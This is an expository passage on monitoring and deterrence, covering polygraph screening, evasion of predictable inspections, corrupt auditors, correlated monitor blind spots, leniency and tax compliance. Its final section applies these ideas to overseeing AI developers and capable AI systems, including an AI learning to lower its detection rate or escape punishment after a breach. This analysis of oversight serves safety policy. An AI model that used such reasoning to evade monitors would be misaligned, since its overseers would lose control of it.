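Changing the test's setting can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. At the setting that catches eight spies, the test also wrongly fails 1,598 loyal employees. For spies to make up half of those who fail the test, it would have to catch the same eight spies while wrongly failing only eight loyal employees.

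The same test would be far more informative in a criminal investigation. If half of 10,000 suspects were guilty, between 83% and 98% of those who failed would be guilty, depending on the test's setting. The National Research Council found that the base rate matters much more than the test's accuracy or setting.

Real polygraphs are probably less accurate than the one in the example. The council considered an accuracy of 0.90 highly unlikely in the field, and spies may learn to control the reactions the machine measures. The council concluded that polygraphs were too inaccurate to rely on for screening employees, although they might deter people who believed they worked.

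#### More alarms than reviewers

If each alarm takes two weeks to investigate, 1,606 alarms would occupy one investigator for more than 60 years. Doctors often have the same problem with screening tests, but they can usually follow up with a more accurate test. The council knew of no such follow-up test for the polygraph.

Suppose the investigators have time for only 400 of the 1,606 alarms and pick them at random. On average, they will reach two of the eight spies. The strict setting also finds two spies but requires only 41 investigations. A more sensitive test therefore catches more spies only if enough reviewers are available to handle the extra alarms.

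Reviewers also miss real cases more often when those cases are rare. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people missed four times as many targets when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did. This may be partly because they get used to answering "nothing there" and answer too soon. Training does not prevent the effect, which *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes also occurs in radiologists and airport screeners. In both jobs, real targets appear well under 1% of the time, according to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*.

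According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of rare targets. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help, including forcing people to answer more slowly. The only one that worked was to mix in short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, but this also increased false alarms.

The s in the inspector's formula therefore depends on how often she sees problems. If she sees them so rarely that she overlooks 40% of them instead of 20%, her monthly chance of finding the blocked exit falls from 32% to 24%.

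### Moving to where nobody is looking

People who break rules can learn where and when inspectors look. Suppose 100 smugglers are divided equally between two roads, and guards on one road stop 80% of the smugglers who use it, or 40 of the 100. If 40 smugglers then switch to the other road, the guards catch only eight. They still stop 80% of the smugglers on their road, so their records may not show the change. Anyone who relied on the old overall rate of 40% would overestimate the risk to smugglers fivefold.

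To save money, many American air pollution monitoring sites measured fine particles only one day in six. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the dates a year ahead, so polluters could emit more on the days when no one was measuring. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare monitored and unmonitored days. Particle pollution near these sites was 1.6% lower on monitored days, and over 7% lower where recent readings had come close to the legal limit. There was no such gap around sites that measured every day, or after a one-in-six-day monitor had closed.

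The average gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days is small, but it can matter at sites close to the legal limit. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found that pollution was about 9% higher on unmonitored days at sites that measured one day in three. Of the sites where air was worse when the monitors were off, 18% would have gone from meeting the standard to failing it if the gap had been counted. The inspectors did not find evidence of deliberate evasion at any particular site. They recommended that the EPA publish the monitoring schedule less widely, and the agency agreed.

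#### Selling forbidden fish in Chile

*Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) describes how offenders adapted during a randomised trial. Chile bans the sale of hake, a popular fish, each September while it breeds. In 2015, officials inspected street markets and fined vendors who sold it $200, about two weeks' earnings. The researchers varied how often inspectors came and how predictable their visits were. They also sent people posing as shoppers to ask for hake.

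The inspections reduced illegal sales but did not end them. Some vendors hid the fish in a cooler and sold it to customers who asked. Others put fresh hake on ice and said they had frozen it in August. The ban covered frozen hake too, but inspectors were more lenient about it.

Predictable inspections became less effective over time, as vendors moved their sales to other days and markets. Frequent inspections also worked less well than infrequent ones. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak attribute this to vendors learning from each visit what the inspectors failed to check.

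In a simple version of their model, a loophole can double the inspection rate needed to stop a vendor. Suppose selling hake gains her $50 a day, and an inspection costs her $200 if she sells openly. She stops selling if she expects an inspection on more than 25% of days. If she learns to hide the fish, she loses $10 a day in lost sales but avoids the fine in 60% of inspections. It then takes inspections on more than 50% of days to stop her. If inspectors double their visits and she learns to hide the fish as a result, they deter her no more than before.

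The trial covered a single month-long ban, so it does not show whether inspectors would have closed the loopholes in later years. A campaign asking consumers not to buy hake in September reduced illegal sales almost as cost-effectively, and the government later expanded it.

### Noticing the act but not the author

Even a monitor that detects every offence may not reveal who committed it. An air monitor measures pollution in a county but usually doesn't show which factory emitted it, and the EPA holds the county responsible.

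Punishing a whole group deters wrongdoing less than punishing only the culprit. Suppose ten factories share the same air, and the government fines all ten whenever an illegal pollution peak occurs. If each of the other nine has a 10% chance of causing a peak in a given month, a factory that complies is still fined 61% of the time (1 − 0.9⁹). A factory that causes a peak is fined every time. Polluting therefore raises its risk of a fine by only 39 percentage points, even though the monitor detects every peak.

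Punishing a whole group also gives its members a reason to help the culprit. Zou found that cities were 10% more likely to issue warnings asking people to reduce pollution on days when monitors were running. Local governments were supposed to help enforce the standard, but they apparently timed the warnings to lower the pollution the monitors recorded.

Enforcers may know who was in charge and still be unable to prove wrongdoing. Olken's *Corruption Lecture* describes an experiment in Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. Some villages learned before they started that their chance of a government audit had risen from 4% to 100%. Engineers measured theft by digging samples out of the finished roads and comparing the materials with the accounts. Even in the villages that were certain to be audited, about 19% of the money was missing, compared with about 28% in the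 others.

The auditors found something wrong in 90% of the villages, but most of it was poor paperwork. A missing receipt for 300 sacks of cement is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that anyone stole them. Olken thinks this may be why theft continued even when audits were certain to happen. Another possible reason is that the villagers didn't believe the auditors would come. Officials' relatives also got more jobs on audited projects, which suggests that some officials found a different way to benefit.

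### Monitors with their own interests

A self-interested inspector who catches an offender may prefer taking a bribe to filing a report. The offender gains too, as long as the bribe is smaller than the fine, so both have a reason to keep quiet.

*Corruption and optimal law enforcement* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2001) gives an example of how much corruption can weaken deterrence. Offenders face an 11% chance of a $10,000 fine, which deters anyone who would gain less than $1,100. If inspectors accept $7,000 not to report them, the expected cost of offending drops to $770. Corrupt inspectors can also threaten to frame innocent people, which costs each innocent person $231 on average. Offending then adds only $539 to a person's expected payments, less than half the original $1,100.

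#### Making the job worth keeping

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed paying enforcers enough to make them afraid of losing their jobs. If an official who takes a bribe b loses the job with probability p, the job must be worth more than the next best one by at least

b(1 − p)/p

The threshold formula applies to the inspector, with the bribe as the gain and the better job as the loss. To deter bribe-taking, the job must be worth one bribe more than the alternative if the risk of dismissal is 50%, and nine bribes more if the risk is 10%.

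Becker and Stigler suggested that officials could pay an entry fee for such a job, so that the state would not have to fund the extra wages. In principle, the state could then check its officials as rarely as it liked, just as Becker's heavy fines allowed it to check citizens rarely. But Olken points out that a government that has collected large entry fees gains by dismissing honest officials and selling their jobs again.

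The risk of dismissal may also depend on how many colleagues are corrupt. Olken considers a case in which an official's chance of exposure equals the share of officials who are honest. To keep an official honest, the job must be worth more than the alternative by a quarter of a bribe if 20% of officials are corrupt, and by four bribes if 80% are. A brief crackdown could therefore have a lasting effect, because the officials it makes honest would raise the risk for the others. *Supervised tax compliance and evasion from a spatial evolutionary game perspective* (2026) simulates regulators who copy colleagues who do better. In these simulations, all regulators become corrupt if hiding corruption costs them nothing.

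Another way to discourage inspectors from taking bribes is to pay them a reward for each violation they report. But Polinsky and Shavell show that the reward also makes it more profitable for inspectors to frame innocent people, and strengthens the threats they can use to extort money from them. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the best reward may be too low to eliminate bribery.

#### Auditors chosen by the people they audit

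A monitor can be biased without anyone paying a bribe. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that 29% of audits under this system falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Plants often paid less for an audit than it would have cost to take the measurements.

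A two-year experiment with 473 plants changed how half of them were audited. Auditors were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers repeated a random 20% of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. Auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

Some auditors worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people. Because the researchers made all the changes together, the experiment can't show which mattered most.

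#### Who checks the last inspector?

Rechecking measurements helps only if the second inspector has a reason to be honest. Strulovici (2020), in *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?*, shows that this can be impossible to arrange when the evidence runs out. Suppose an athlete gives two blood samples, as athletes often do, and different laboratories test them one after the other. After the second test no blood is left, so nobody can check the result. If the second laboratory cares only about its own payoff, it will report whatever benefits it or skip the test. Its report then doesn't show whether the first was true, and so gives the first laboratory no reason to be honest either.

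The argument also works with 1,000 samples. The last laboratory has no reason to be honest, so neither does the one before it, and so on back to the first. Strulovici proves that no system of rewards and penalties can solve this problem if investigators work in sequence, don't care about the truth, and draw on a supply of evidence with a known upper limit.

The result does not apply when people can examine the evidence repeatedly, as they can with a mathematical proof. Rewarding self-interested investigators for reports that later checks confirm can then be enough to keep them honest. An inspectorate can therefore make its staff easier to trust by preserving evidence so that others can re-examine it. Where it can't, it needs at least some investigators who care about the truth for its own sake.

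### Who will bear the cost of punishing?

Where there is no paid inspector, someone has to take on the burden of confronting the wrongdoer. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* explains that members who cooperate but leave the punishing to others benefit from it without sharing that burden, so they do better than those who punish. If people copy whoever does best, punishers gradually disappear, and cheating becomes advantageous again.

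Suppose one person is enough to stop a cheat, stopping him is worth 10 to each member of a group, and whoever confronts him loses 5. Each member would act if nobody else did, but would prefer somebody else to do it. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann called this the volunteer's dilemma. In the equilibrium where everyone has the same probability of acting, the chance that nobody acts rises from 25% in a group of two to 46% in a group of ten, so more witnesses make it less likely that anyone will punish the cheat.

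If stopping him were worth only 2 to each of the ten members, the group would still gain 20 at a cost of 5. But no self-interested member would act, because whoever did would lose 3.

The group could also punish members who fail to punish. *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* calls these members second-order free riders because they benefit from other people's punishing, just as cheats benefit from other people's cooperation. But punishing them also burdens the punisher, so members again have a reason to leave it to others.

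Many groups therefore pay someone to punish for them. Ozono, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Solving the second-order free rider problem in a public goods game*, tested an arrangement in which followers could contribute to a fund that their leader could use to punish any of them, whether for cheating or for not contributing to the fund. A tax can pay for a similar institution, but *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation* (2024) points out that people who cheat and evade the tax may bribe the institution's members to give them a good reputation.

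### The cost of the last few points

Suppose each check costs $100 and independently catches 70% of violations. The second check catches 70% of the 30% that the first missed, which adds 21 percentage points. A third adds about six and a fourth about two. The cost of each added point therefore rises from $1.43 with the first check to about $16 with the third and about $53 with the fourth.

Costs do not always rise this way. Zou cites 1993 EPA figures showing that an air monitor cost about $21,000 a year if it ran one day in six and $41,000 if it ran every day. Six times as many measurements cost only about twice as much, because much of the expense did not depend on how often the monitor ran. Increasing coverage can be cheap once the equipment is in place, but finding the violations that good equipment still misses is usually more expensive.

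Monitoring also burdens the people who are monitored. In the polygraph example, switching from the strict to the sensitive setting catches six more spies but puts 1,559 more loyal employees under suspicion, or about 260 for each additional spy. Investigators may look into these employees' finances, travel and friendships. The National Research Council warned that such tests could harm morale and make good people avoid the job, so a security agency could lose some of the staff it most needs.

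### Adding more monitors

Three monitors that each notice 70% of violations will together notice 97% (1 − 0.3³), but only if they fail independently. If some violations are invisible to all of them, adding more monitors of the same kind won't help catch those violations. The table assumes that 10% of violations are invisible to every monitor and that each monitor notices 70% of the rest.

| Number of monitors | Independent failures | Shared blind spot in 10% of cases |
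|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 63% |
| 2 | 91% | 82% |
| 3 | 97% | 88% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | just under 90% |

However many monitors there are, together they can never notice more than 90% of violations. An organisation that tested each monitor separately and multiplied the failure rates would not find this limit. To find it, the organisation would have to plant many kinds of violations and record which ones all the monitors missed.

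Blind spots can come from shared training, shared data, the same forged document or the task itself. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed targets, and one of them, having two people search together, did not help. Both people were looking for something they hardly ever saw, and each may have relied on the other.

More monitors also produce more false alarms. If each of three independent monitors wrongly flags 5% of innocent people, about 14% of innocent people will be flagged by at least one. Acting only when at least two monitors agree reduces this to 0.7% and still catches 78% of violations, more than a single monitor would. This too depends on the monitors making independent mistakes.

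### Paying people who already know

Colleagues often know about wrongdoing that no inspector could find, and can say who did it. In the United States, the False Claims Act lets private individuals sue companies that defraud the government. The person who sues usually receives 15% to 30% of any money recovered. A separate programme pays people whose information leads to large penalties for breaking securities law.

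Some evidence suggests that such rewards work. In a 2010 study, Dyck, Morse and Zingales looked at who had revealed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees had revealed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the government pays many of the bills and the False Claims Act often applies, but only 14% in other industries. Health care may differ in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

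The study also shows why employees might need a large reward. Of the whistleblowers whose names became public, 82% said their employer had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. Suppose an employee who reports wrongdoing has a 10% chance of receiving $1 million and an 80% chance of losing a job worth $300,000 more to her than any other she could get. On average she would gain $100,000 and lose $240,000, so if she is self-interested, she will keep quiet.

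Raising the reward would change her decision, but it would also encourage others to make weak or invented accusations. Reviewers have to investigate these too, so a popular reward scheme can overload them, as a sensitive test can. Employees might also let a fraud grow before reporting it if their share depends on the amount recovered.

### Leniency for the first to confess

The immunity that competition authorities offer to the first cartel member to confess works similarly. Because the others still pay in full, the members are in much the same situation as Tucker's two prisoners.

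Suppose two firms form a cartel. Continuing it is worth 5 to each, and a convicted firm pays a fine of 10. If both keep quiet and the chance of conviction is 15%, each can expect 5 − 1.5, or 3.5. A firm that confesses first pays no fine but loses the cartel's profits, so it gets 0. As long as each firm trusts the other to keep quiet, neither confesses.

But if one firm expects the other to confess, keeping quiet would cost it 10. If it tries to confess first, it has an even chance of escaping the fine, so it loses 5 on average. The fear that the other firm will confess can therefore break up a cartel that would otherwise have continued. And if an investigation raises the chance of conviction above 50%, confessing is better even for a firm that is certain the other will keep quiet. Leniency thus works best when the authorities already have some chance of catching the cartel without help.

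The United States made its leniency programme for cartels much more generous in 1993, when it guaranteed immunity to the first firm to confess before an investigation began. Applications rose from about one a year to about one a month. This increase alone does not show that the programme reduced collusion, because many firms may have been confessing to cartels that were already failing.

Nathan Miller looked for better evidence in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009). If leniency improves detection, the authorities should discover more cartels soon after it begins. If it also deters new ones, discoveries should later fall below their original level, because there are fewer cartels to find. Miller found both the rise and the fall. The later fall could also mean that the surviving cartels were better hidden, so the evidence that leniency helped expose existing cartels is stronger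 than the evidence that it deterred new ones.

Laboratory experiments can measure cartels that nobody reports. Maria Bigoni and colleagues, in *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (2012), found that leniency for subjects who reported their cartel led to fewer cartels but made the surviving ones more stable. When these subjects also received a reward, prices fell to the competitive level.

The two-firm example suggests why. A reward of 4 makes confessing better than keeping quiet, from which a firm expects 3.5 even if it trusts its partner. Firms that form cartels and take turns reporting them would lose money as long as the reward is smaller than the fine. If one firm receives 4 and the other pays 10, they lose an average of 3 each.

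Whistleblower rewards and leniency depend on somebody else knowing about the offence. A forger who works alone has no partner who might confess first and no colleague who could report the forgery for a reward.

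## Whether people obey because they fear being caught

Someone who forges a receipt alone and carefully will probably avoid being caught, yet many people who could do this never try. The enforcement argument's first premise is that agents care only about their own payoff, so it can't easily explain their honesty. People respond to the risk of being caught, but many also obey when that risk is very small.

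### What happens when the police arrive

Places with a lot of crime tend to hire more police, so a simple comparison of cities can make police look useless or harmful. Researchers therefore look for cases where the number of police changed for reasons other than crime. Nagin mentions an extreme case from September 1944, when German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force. Robbery and other street crimes rose sharply, while fraud, which visible police affect less, changed less.

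In July 1994, terrorists attacked a Jewish community centre in Buenos Aires, and the government put police on 24-hour guard on blocks with Jewish institutions. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2004) compared car thefts on these blocks with thefts on other blocks in three neighbourhoods from April to December. Thefts on the guarded blocks fell by 75% relative to the others, but the police had no appreciable effect outside the narrow area they guarded.

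That figure may be too high. Donohue, Ho and Leahy point out in *Do Police Reduce Crime?* that the city moved police from unprotected blocks to protected ones. If thefts then rose on the unprotected blocks, the comparison makes the guards look more effective than they were. Such a rise would be hard to detect. If one block in 20 were protected and every theft prevented there moved to an unprotected block, thefts on the unprotected blocks would rise by only about 4%.

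Other studies have also linked more policing to less crime. In Washington, police presence around the National Mall reportedly rose by half during terror alerts in 2002 and 2003, and crime there fell. A research brief from the Cato Institute reports that the Buenos Aires study and a similar one after the London bombings of 2005 both imply that 10% more police means about 3.5% less crime. In a randomised experiment in Minneapolis, doubling patrols at the worst addresses reduced calls about crime by 6% to 13%. Nagin also cites a review of nine such trials. Seven found significant reductions, and there was no sign that much crime had moved to the surrounding streets.

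The evidence that longer sentences deter crime is weaker. Under California's "three strikes" law, people with two serious convictions faced at least 25 years in prison for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20% lower than that of similar people who had been tried for a second serious offence but convicted of a lesser one. In Richmond, Virginia, the threat of much longer federal sentences for gun crimes had no apparent effect. In *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment*, Durlauf and Nagin (2009) tentatively conclude that moving money from prisons to the police could probably reduce crime at no extra cost.

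Nearly all this evidence is about the chance of arrest, and much of it is about police who prevent a crime by standing nearby. A thief who sees a guard beside a car expects to be caught almost at once, so the results don't show that raising a 2% risk to 4% would deter anyone. Tyler cites an estimate that a risk below about 30% has little or no effect on behaviour.

Mears and Stafford (2025), in *Getting Deterrence Right*, point out that fear of punishment might lead people to commit fewer crimes or none. The police studies count offences, so they show that guards deter some people who would otherwise steal, but not why everyone else left the cars alone before the guards arrived.

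### Counting the same crimes twice

Many older studies that rank the certainty of punishment above its severity as a deterrent compare American states, and their ranking may partly reflect errors in counting offences. They measure crime as recorded offences per head, and certainty as arrests or prison admissions per recorded offence. If a state records too many offences, its crime rate looks too high and its certainty of punishment too low, which can make certainty look like a stronger deterrent than it is.

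Suppose two states each have a million people, 10,000 burglaries and 1,000 arrests. The police record 5,000 of the burglaries in one state and 8,000 in the other. The recorded figures show 500 burglaries per 100,000 people and an arrest rate of 20% in the first state, and 800 burglaries per 100,000 and a rate of 12.5% in the second. A researcher would see less crime where arrest is more certain, although both states have the same number of burglaries and arrests. Durlauf and Nagin count this problem among the most serious flaws in the studies of the 1960s and 1970s.

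*Certainty, Severity, and their Relative Deterrent Effects* argues that certainty may appear to deter crime more than severity does because studies use ratios such as arrests per offence. In 1970 data from 32 states, the usual kind of model links a 1% higher arrest rate to 1.9% fewer robberies, and 1% more time in prison to 0.7% fewer. When the paper enters arrests, convictions, months in prison and offences as separate quantities, only time in prison is still significantly linked to less crime, for both robbery and burglary.

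The new model is poor evidence about deterrence by either certainty or severity, because it models offences per head while holding the number of offences fixed, which leaves only the population free to vary. The objection to the older ratios is still a good one, but it doesn't apply to the Buenos Aires or Minneapolis studies, which did not measure certainty by dividing arrests by offences.

### Stealing in the laboratory

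In an experiment, researchers can set the probability of detection and the penalty. Hörisch and Strassmair (2008) put 258 students into pairs in *An experimental test of the deterrence hypothesis*, giving one student in each pair 50 points and the other 90. The poorer student could take any amount from the richer one. If the computer detected this, the taker gained nothing from it and paid a fixed fine. The table shows what students took in their first round.

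| Detection probability | Fine | Taker's expected total after taking all 90 | Average amount taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 140 | 65.0 |
| 60% | 6 | 82.4 | 69.8 |
| 50% | 25 | 82.5 | 67.8 |
| 60% | 20 | 74 | 81.7 |
| 70% | 40 | 49 | 62.5 |
| 80% | 40 | 36 | 24.5 |

Takers who left the other student's points alone kept their own 50. Purely self-interested students who were indifferent to risk would therefore have taken everything unless the fine was 40, in which case they would have taken nothing. The heaviest threat did deter most students, but a moderate one increased taking. The share who took everything rose from slightly under half with no penalty to more than 80% with a 60% chance of a 20-point fine.

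The penalty may have weakened the students' sense of fairness, or they may have wanted both people to do equally well on average. With no penalty, a student can do this by taking 20 points, which leaves each person with 70. With a 60% chance of detection and a fine of 20, the student has to take 65 points, which leaves each with an average of 64.

Hörisch and Strassmair prefer the first explanation because the effect seemed to last. Students who had already played with a weak penalty took 81 points on average when there was no penalty, compared with 65 for those who had not. But each group had only 19 takers, and the difference could be due to chance.

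In the experiment, more certain punishment deterred students no better than more severe punishment. A 60% chance of losing 6 points and a 50% chance of losing 25 made taking everything almost equally profitable, and students took about the same amount under each. Of the 19 takers who faced both, 15 took the same amount each time.

*Certainty and Severity of Punishment in Crime and Corruption Deterrence* (Jing and Riyanto, 2022) lists other experiments, some in which the certainty of punishment deterred more and some in which its severity did. One from 1995 found that students responded more to severity and prisoners more to certainty, so experiments on students may be a poor guide to how offenders behave.

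In Jing and Riyanto's own experiment, subjects played inspectors who could accept bribes but might lose their wages if caught. When detection was likely, making it more likely reduced both bribery and the crimes that bribes concealed. When detection was unlikely, neither a somewhat higher risk nor a higher wage helped, and the higher wage increased bribery. This fits the idea that small risks hardly deter people, though a purely calculating inspector would compare only the bribe with the expected loss.

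### How much of obedience fear explains

Criminologists also ask people how likely they think they are to be caught, and compare the answers with what they have done or intend to do. People who expect to be caught generally report less offending, but Tyler's review describes the link as weak. In a 1993 study of drug laws, differences in perceived risk accounted for only about 5% of the variation in drug use.

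Fear could still account for more than 5% of obedience. If everyone believes that robbing a police station leads to arrest, differences in belief can't explain who robs police stations, even if fear stops everyone from doing it. But the surveys may exaggerate the effect of fear, because people who break the law and escape may then lower their estimate of the risk.

Tyler ranks legitimacy, the belief that an authority has a right to be obeyed, above fear as a reason people obey. This belief depends heavily on whether the authority treats people fairly, for example by listening to their side and explaining its decisions. Much of the evidence about legitimacy comes from surveys, so it may be hard to separate cause from effect. Fairness and enforcement can work together. In one trial, police trained to treat people fairly patrolled high-crime areas. Crime fell, and people's belief in the legitimacy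 of the police rose.

### Why so many people pay their taxes

In 1972, the economists Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied Becker's approach to tax evasion. A taxpayer with income W pays tax at a rate t and decides how much income, H, to hide. An audit happens with probability p and uncovers everything, and she then has to pay πH, which covers both the missing tax and a penalty. She is left with

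W − t(W − H) without an audit

W − t(W − H) − πH with an audit

She chooses the H that gives her the highest expected utility, which takes into account how much she dislikes risk. Each dollar she hides saves her t for certain and costs her π with probability p. It therefore pays to hide at least something whenever

pπ < t

With the 20% American civil penalty, π is 1.2t, which gives the 83% threshold found earlier. Her dislike of risk doesn't change the threshold, because a small enough gamble carries hardly any risk, but it does limit how much she hides.

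In practice it would hardly limit her. Suppose she earns $100,000, owes 30% in tax and faces the 1995 audit rate of 1.7%. If she declares everything, she keeps $70,000. If she declares nothing, she has a 98.3% chance of keeping $100,000 and a 1.7% chance of ending up with $64,000. In a standard version of the model, she hides everything unless she is cautious enough to accept about $53,000 for certain over an even chance of $50,000 or $100,000. At this audit rate, she would be fully honest only if she thought being caught would cost her 58 times the tax she had hidden, on top of the tax itself.

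Yet the IRS estimates that Americans paid about 85% of the tax they owed for 2022 on time. Third-party reports explain much of this, since they make wages hard to hide. But the model predicts that taxpayers would leave out nearly all of the income that nobody else reports, whereas the IRS estimates that they leave out about 55% of it.

Fear may explain part of the remaining 45%. The IRS chooses many of its audits by looking for suspicious returns, so a plumber who declared no income would face more than the average risk. Some people also overestimate the risk or worry about criminal charges, and audit threats had some effect on self-reported income in the Danish experiment. But if the civil penalty were the only reason people declared everything, they would have to believe that the chance of detection was at least 83%.

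### Paying to punish strangers

The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter tested whether people would punish cheats when they had nothing to gain by it. In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), they put 240 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 units of money in every round. For each unit a student contributed to a common project, all four members received 0.4. A student therefore lost 0.6 on each unit contributed, but if everyone contributed everything, each would end up with 32 units, compared with 20 if nobody contributed.

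In half the rounds, the students could see what the others had contributed and pay 1 unit to take 3 from any of them. No two students met in more than one round, so someone who punished a cheat could not benefit if the cheat behaved better afterwards. If all the students had been self-interested, none would have paid to punish, and nobody would have had a reason to fear punishment.

Of the students, 84% punished someone at least once, and most often above-average contributors punished below-average ones. In the last round with punishment, more than three quarters of the students contributed at least 15 of their 20 units, whereas in the last round without it, about three quarters contributed five or fewer.

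The experiment gives the enforcement argument some support, since cooperation largely collapsed when nobody could punish. But the threat that sustained cooperation came from people willing to lose money to punish strangers.

When Gächter and others repeated the experiment around the world, students in some cities, including Athens and Muscat, often punished people who had contributed more than they had themselves. Punishment therefore helps cooperation only where people mostly use it against cheats.

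An earlier experiment suggests why contributions fall without punishment. In 2001, Urs Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr asked 44 students how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. About half would give more if the others gave more, and about 30% would give nothing regardless of what the others gave. In a group with both types, people willing to cooperate may therefore give less each time they see others giving little, until almost nobody contributes.

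### A fine for collecting children late

Penalties can also weaken a motive that already made people comply. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, but parents sometimes came late, so a teacher had to wait with their children. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who were more than ten minutes late. They removed the fine 12 weeks later.

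| Average number of late collections per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Parents' lateness roughly doubled in the centres that introduced a fine for it, and it stayed high after they dropped the fine. Teachers recorded who came late, so parents could expect to be caught every time, but the fine still didn't deter them.

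An earlier draft (Gneezy and Rustichini 1998) included a seventh centre that introduced the fine, and lateness there hardly changed. The published article leaves out two of the original 12 centres because their records were incomplete. With the seventh centre included, the average still rises from 7.8 to 14.9 late collections a week, so the main result doesn't depend on leaving it out.

One explanation is that parents had felt they should not take advantage of a teacher's kindness, and the fine made her extra time something they could buy. That time was also cheap. A babysitter in Israel charged 15 to 20 shekels an hour, and few parents came more than half an hour late. This explanation needs a further assumption to account for why parents did not become reluctant to arrive late again when the fine ended.

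Another explanation requires no moral feelings. The parents' contract did not mention a penalty for lateness, so they might have feared that a centre would eventually refuse to take their child. From the fine, they could infer that nothing worse would happen, and they would still know this after the centres dropped the fine. Gneezy and Rustichini show that perfectly selfish parents could behave this way, and conclude that they can't tell from their evidence which of the two explanations is right.

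A third possibility is that the fine led a few parents to come late and others followed, because being late matters less when the teacher already has to stay for someone else.

The result may also be unusual. In later survey experiments, people who imagined being parents at a day-care centre or filling in a tax return said they would break the rules less if there was a fine. They went back to their earlier answers when the fine was removed. People may not behave as they say they would, but Gneezy and Rustichini also accept that a large enough fine would reduce lateness.

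### Restraining a few and reassuring the rest

These findings fit a population with mixed motives better than one in which everyone is self-interested. Suppose a town has 1,000 taxpayers. 100 always pay, 600 pay as long as at least 80% of the town does, and 300 are self-interested and pay only if the detection probability is at least 20%. If the detection probability is 25%, everyone pays. If it falls to 15%, the self-interested people stop paying, which brings compliance down to 70%. The 600 then stop too, leaving 100 people who pay.

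Fear of being caught kept only 300 of the 900 people honest. The other 600 were willing to pay as long as they knew that not too many others were cheating, and enforcement gave them that assurance. Someone who saw only these totals might wrongly conclude that fear had kept all 900 honest.

Suppose instead that only 100 people are self-interested, 800 pay as long as most others do, and 100 always pay. Even with no inspectors, 90% of the town pays. If everyone is self-interested, nobody pays when the detection probability is 15%. Compliance at the same detection probability can therefore be 10%, 90% or zero, depending on people's motives.

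This makes the human record weak evidence about agents that have only self-interest. Most people pay their taxes even where audits are rare, but that doesn't show that so few audits would deter such agents. The chance of being caught needed to deter them depends only on what they could gain and lose, and knowing that others are honest would not make them more likely to comply. In one respect they would be easier to control than the parents in Haifa, because they have no sense of obligation for a fine to weaken.

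Purely self-interested wrongdoers would also be harder to catch. Tyler points out that people who think the authorities deserve their help are more likely to report crimes, identify offenders and serve on juries. Many of them gain little or nothing by helping. If everyone were self-interested, an enforcer would have to pay for this help or do without it, so the detection rates that human police forces achieve may depend on people who aren't purely self-interested.

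## Overseeing AI developers and AI systems that may escape punishment

A threat of punishment restrains a self-interested agent only if somebody can carry it out. The police are usually stronger than a burglar, but a regulator may not be stronger than a very large company, and people may not be stronger than a very capable AI system. For a threat to bind a powerful agent, four conditions must hold:

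- The agent values something that others can take away.
- The enforcer can still take it away after the breach.
- Detection doesn't become less likely as the agent becomes more capable.
- The loss outweighs the gain at the actual detection probability.

If an enforcer has nothing to take away from an agent, punishment leaves the agent no worse off than honesty would. In the threshold formula, (T − C)/(T − R), R then equals C, so the threshold is 100%. If the breach leaves the enforcer unable to punish, as when Hobbes's Foole wins a kingdom, the wrongdoer keeps everything even if everyone knows what he did. R then equals T, and no detection probability is high enough to deter him.

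As an agent becomes more capable, a threat of punishment can stop deterring it even if its threshold stays the same. An agent with a threshold of 40% complies while inspectors catch 60% of breaches. If it learns to halve that rate to 30%, the threat no longer works, even though the penalty hasn't changed.

### What a developer stands to lose

AI companies have plenty to lose and can still be taken to court after a breach, but the fines for breaking the new American state laws on AI safety are small. New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027, places its main duties on "large frontier developers". The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) defines these as companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train AI models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report serious incidents.

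Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026), the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 18 hours of revenue.

Suppose that breaking a rule gains a developer $10 million, perhaps because it can release a model a few weeks early. If the developer loses that gain when caught and must pay the maximum first fine of $1 million, G is 10 and L is 1, so the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. But the section provides only for a fine. If the developer keeps the $10 million, it comes out $9 million ahead even if it is certain to be fined.

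An amendment cut the Act's fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The table shows the effect on a developer that gains $10 million.

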